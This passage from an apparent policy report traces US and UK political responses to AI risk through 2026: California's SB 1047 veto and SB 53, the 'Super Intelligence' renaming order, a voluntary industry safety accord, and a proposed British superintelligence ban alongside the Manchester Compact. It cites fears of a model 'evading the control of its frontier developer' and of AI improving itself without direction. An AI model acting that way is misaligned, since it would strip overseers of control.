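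The fear of losing control clearly shaped the bill, since the shutdown rule only makes sense if somebody might need to stop a model quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

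Newsom thought of AI as a product whose safety depends on where people use it. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month he had told a technology conference that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and in the same few weeks he signed 17 other AI bills, including some on deepfakes. His reasons were coherent, but the companies had lobbied hard, and he probably wouldn't have said so if he had given in to them.

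Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who speak out. It dropped the earlier bill's requirement to build in a complete shutdown but still reflects the fear behind it, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

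### From safety to winning

J. D. Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025, with its line about "hand-wringing", was a deliberate answer to Bletchley. He began by telling the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He also advised governments to consider, when a dominant company asks for safety rules, whether the rules would help the public or the company. This was Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, and it shows that Vance had followed the debate about warnings and built his case against them.

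The 2024 election had already changed American policy before the speech. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Trump's administration has mostly described AI as a strategic asset, and it called its July 2025 plan "Winning the Race". GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes Trump's claim in the plan that AI could "reshape the global balance of power". Yet the plan also recommended research on how to interpret and control AI systems. Some of the safety researchers' agenda survived as part of national security policy, much as Britain's institute did when it changed its name.

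In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump again rejected "overly burdensome regulation" but conceded that advanced AI would "introduce new national security considerations". Anthropic had announced its Mythos model two months earlier, and that model's ability to find security flaws is a more likely cause of the concession than warnings that AI is an alien threat.

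Treating AI as a strategic asset has also led to some of the toughest rules. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and companies that break export controls can face criminal charges. In June 2026, the government used the same kind of power against two of Anthropic's models. So far, officials worried about China have done more to advance binding limits on AI than those worried about superintelligence.

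### Calling everything superintelligence

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, Trump signed an order that changed the government's word for AI. Under the order, quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the executive branch must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and will no longer recognise the old name or its abbreviation wherever the order applies.

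The new name covers the same systems as the old one. As the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. That definition includes spam filters, which have been in use for decades, whereas superintelligence as this report and most people who warn about it use the word does not yet exist.

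*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations a week before the order that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, an explanation unrelated to danger. He also held a poll on his social network, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes *Politico*'s more critical description of the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

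The word "superintelligence" owes much of its fame to Bostrom's book and to later campaigns to ban the technology. Trump turned it into a compliment without entirely removing the old meaning. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes him as saying of the technology in early December, "Sometimes it might be too super."

The change could cause trouble for legislators. Maas warns that courts often read a legal term according to its ordinary meaning, which may differ from the experts' meaning. If Congress adopted the government's usage, a bill to ban superintelligence, such as the one Sanders and Casar announced in September, would sound as if it banned even spam filters. Drafters can avoid the problem by defining the word in the bill, but opponents could still exploit the confusion in speeches.

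So far the effect has been mainly on websites. On 2 October, Inside the Suits found 45 uses of "AI" on the government's AI.gov site and none of "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to propose a new legal definition. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* says companies' immediate difficulty is handling two vocabularies, since state laws and contracts still refer to AI.

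### A "morally binding" accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also had technology executives sign a safety agreement at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The agreement refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

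Most of the accord treats an AI developer rather like a bank, using the controls, audits and boards familiar from company accounts, though its title may sound like Bostrom. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it also covers protections against unintended system access, a mild form of containment. The pact is voluntary, so it is far from a prohibition. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance told reporters that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

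Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures, and they are the simplest explanation for it. The warnings may have added urgency, as may the November elections, then five weeks away. Many voters were angry about data centres, which Trump defended at the same event, according to The Straits Times.

The accord includes only one of the three steps Amodei had proposed earlier that month, the use of outside evaluators. Even that may owe little to him, because seven companies had already promised Biden in July 2023 that independent experts would test their models. Basu sums up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

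On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's research chief, the head of the government's personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Including the intelligence and Pentagon officials suggests that Trump still sees AI as a strategic asset. The FTC chairman may matter more to the companies, because the commission can act against businesses that deceive the public, and a broken promise about safety might count as deception.

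The promises became more specific in December. Reuters reported on the 3rd that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Deadlines make it possible to check which companies have kept their promises, but they don't establish what an auditor should do after finding that a model is dangerous, which is the question the more frightening warnings raise.

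### A British bill and a Manchester compact

British politicians have used stronger language. By mid-September 2026, 70 MPs and peers from several parties had asked the prime minister to adopt an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reports that they also wanted Britain to lead efforts towards an international agreement "prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI altogether".

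This is the existential-risk framing with its full remedy, a ban backed by a treaty. It came within days of Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply, though the recent attack on Hugging Face was also on people's minds. The seventy members make up about one in twenty of the two houses. They can put a subject on the agenda, but a bill of this kind has little chance of passing unless the government adopts it.

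The prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered part of their request on 30 November, when his office published his appeal, "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI". Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

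Burnham sees much the same danger as the parliamentarians, and his worry about self-improvement goes back through Amodei to I. J. Good. But his remedy is much weaker, since he proposed shared principles instead of a prohibition. He indicated that these principles should come before any British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. Like SB 53, his proposal reflects the fear of losing control without imposing a ban.

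It is hard to tell how much the recent warnings contributed. Burnham could have taken most of the compact from the Bletchley summit, where Britain had already persuaded 28 countries to treat control of AI as a concern, and the summer's incidents gave him a reason to return to the subject. A British prime minister also benefits from hosting a major agreement on any subject.

He will need the support of the Americans, who have been discouraging. According to Wiley, Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid creating new international structures that could hold back innovation. In November Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave his country "in a deep second position". Independent checks should be the easiest part of the compact for Washington to accept, because the accord of 29 September already includes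 them. Any clause about superintelligence will be harder, if only because the British and American delegations will mean different things by the word.
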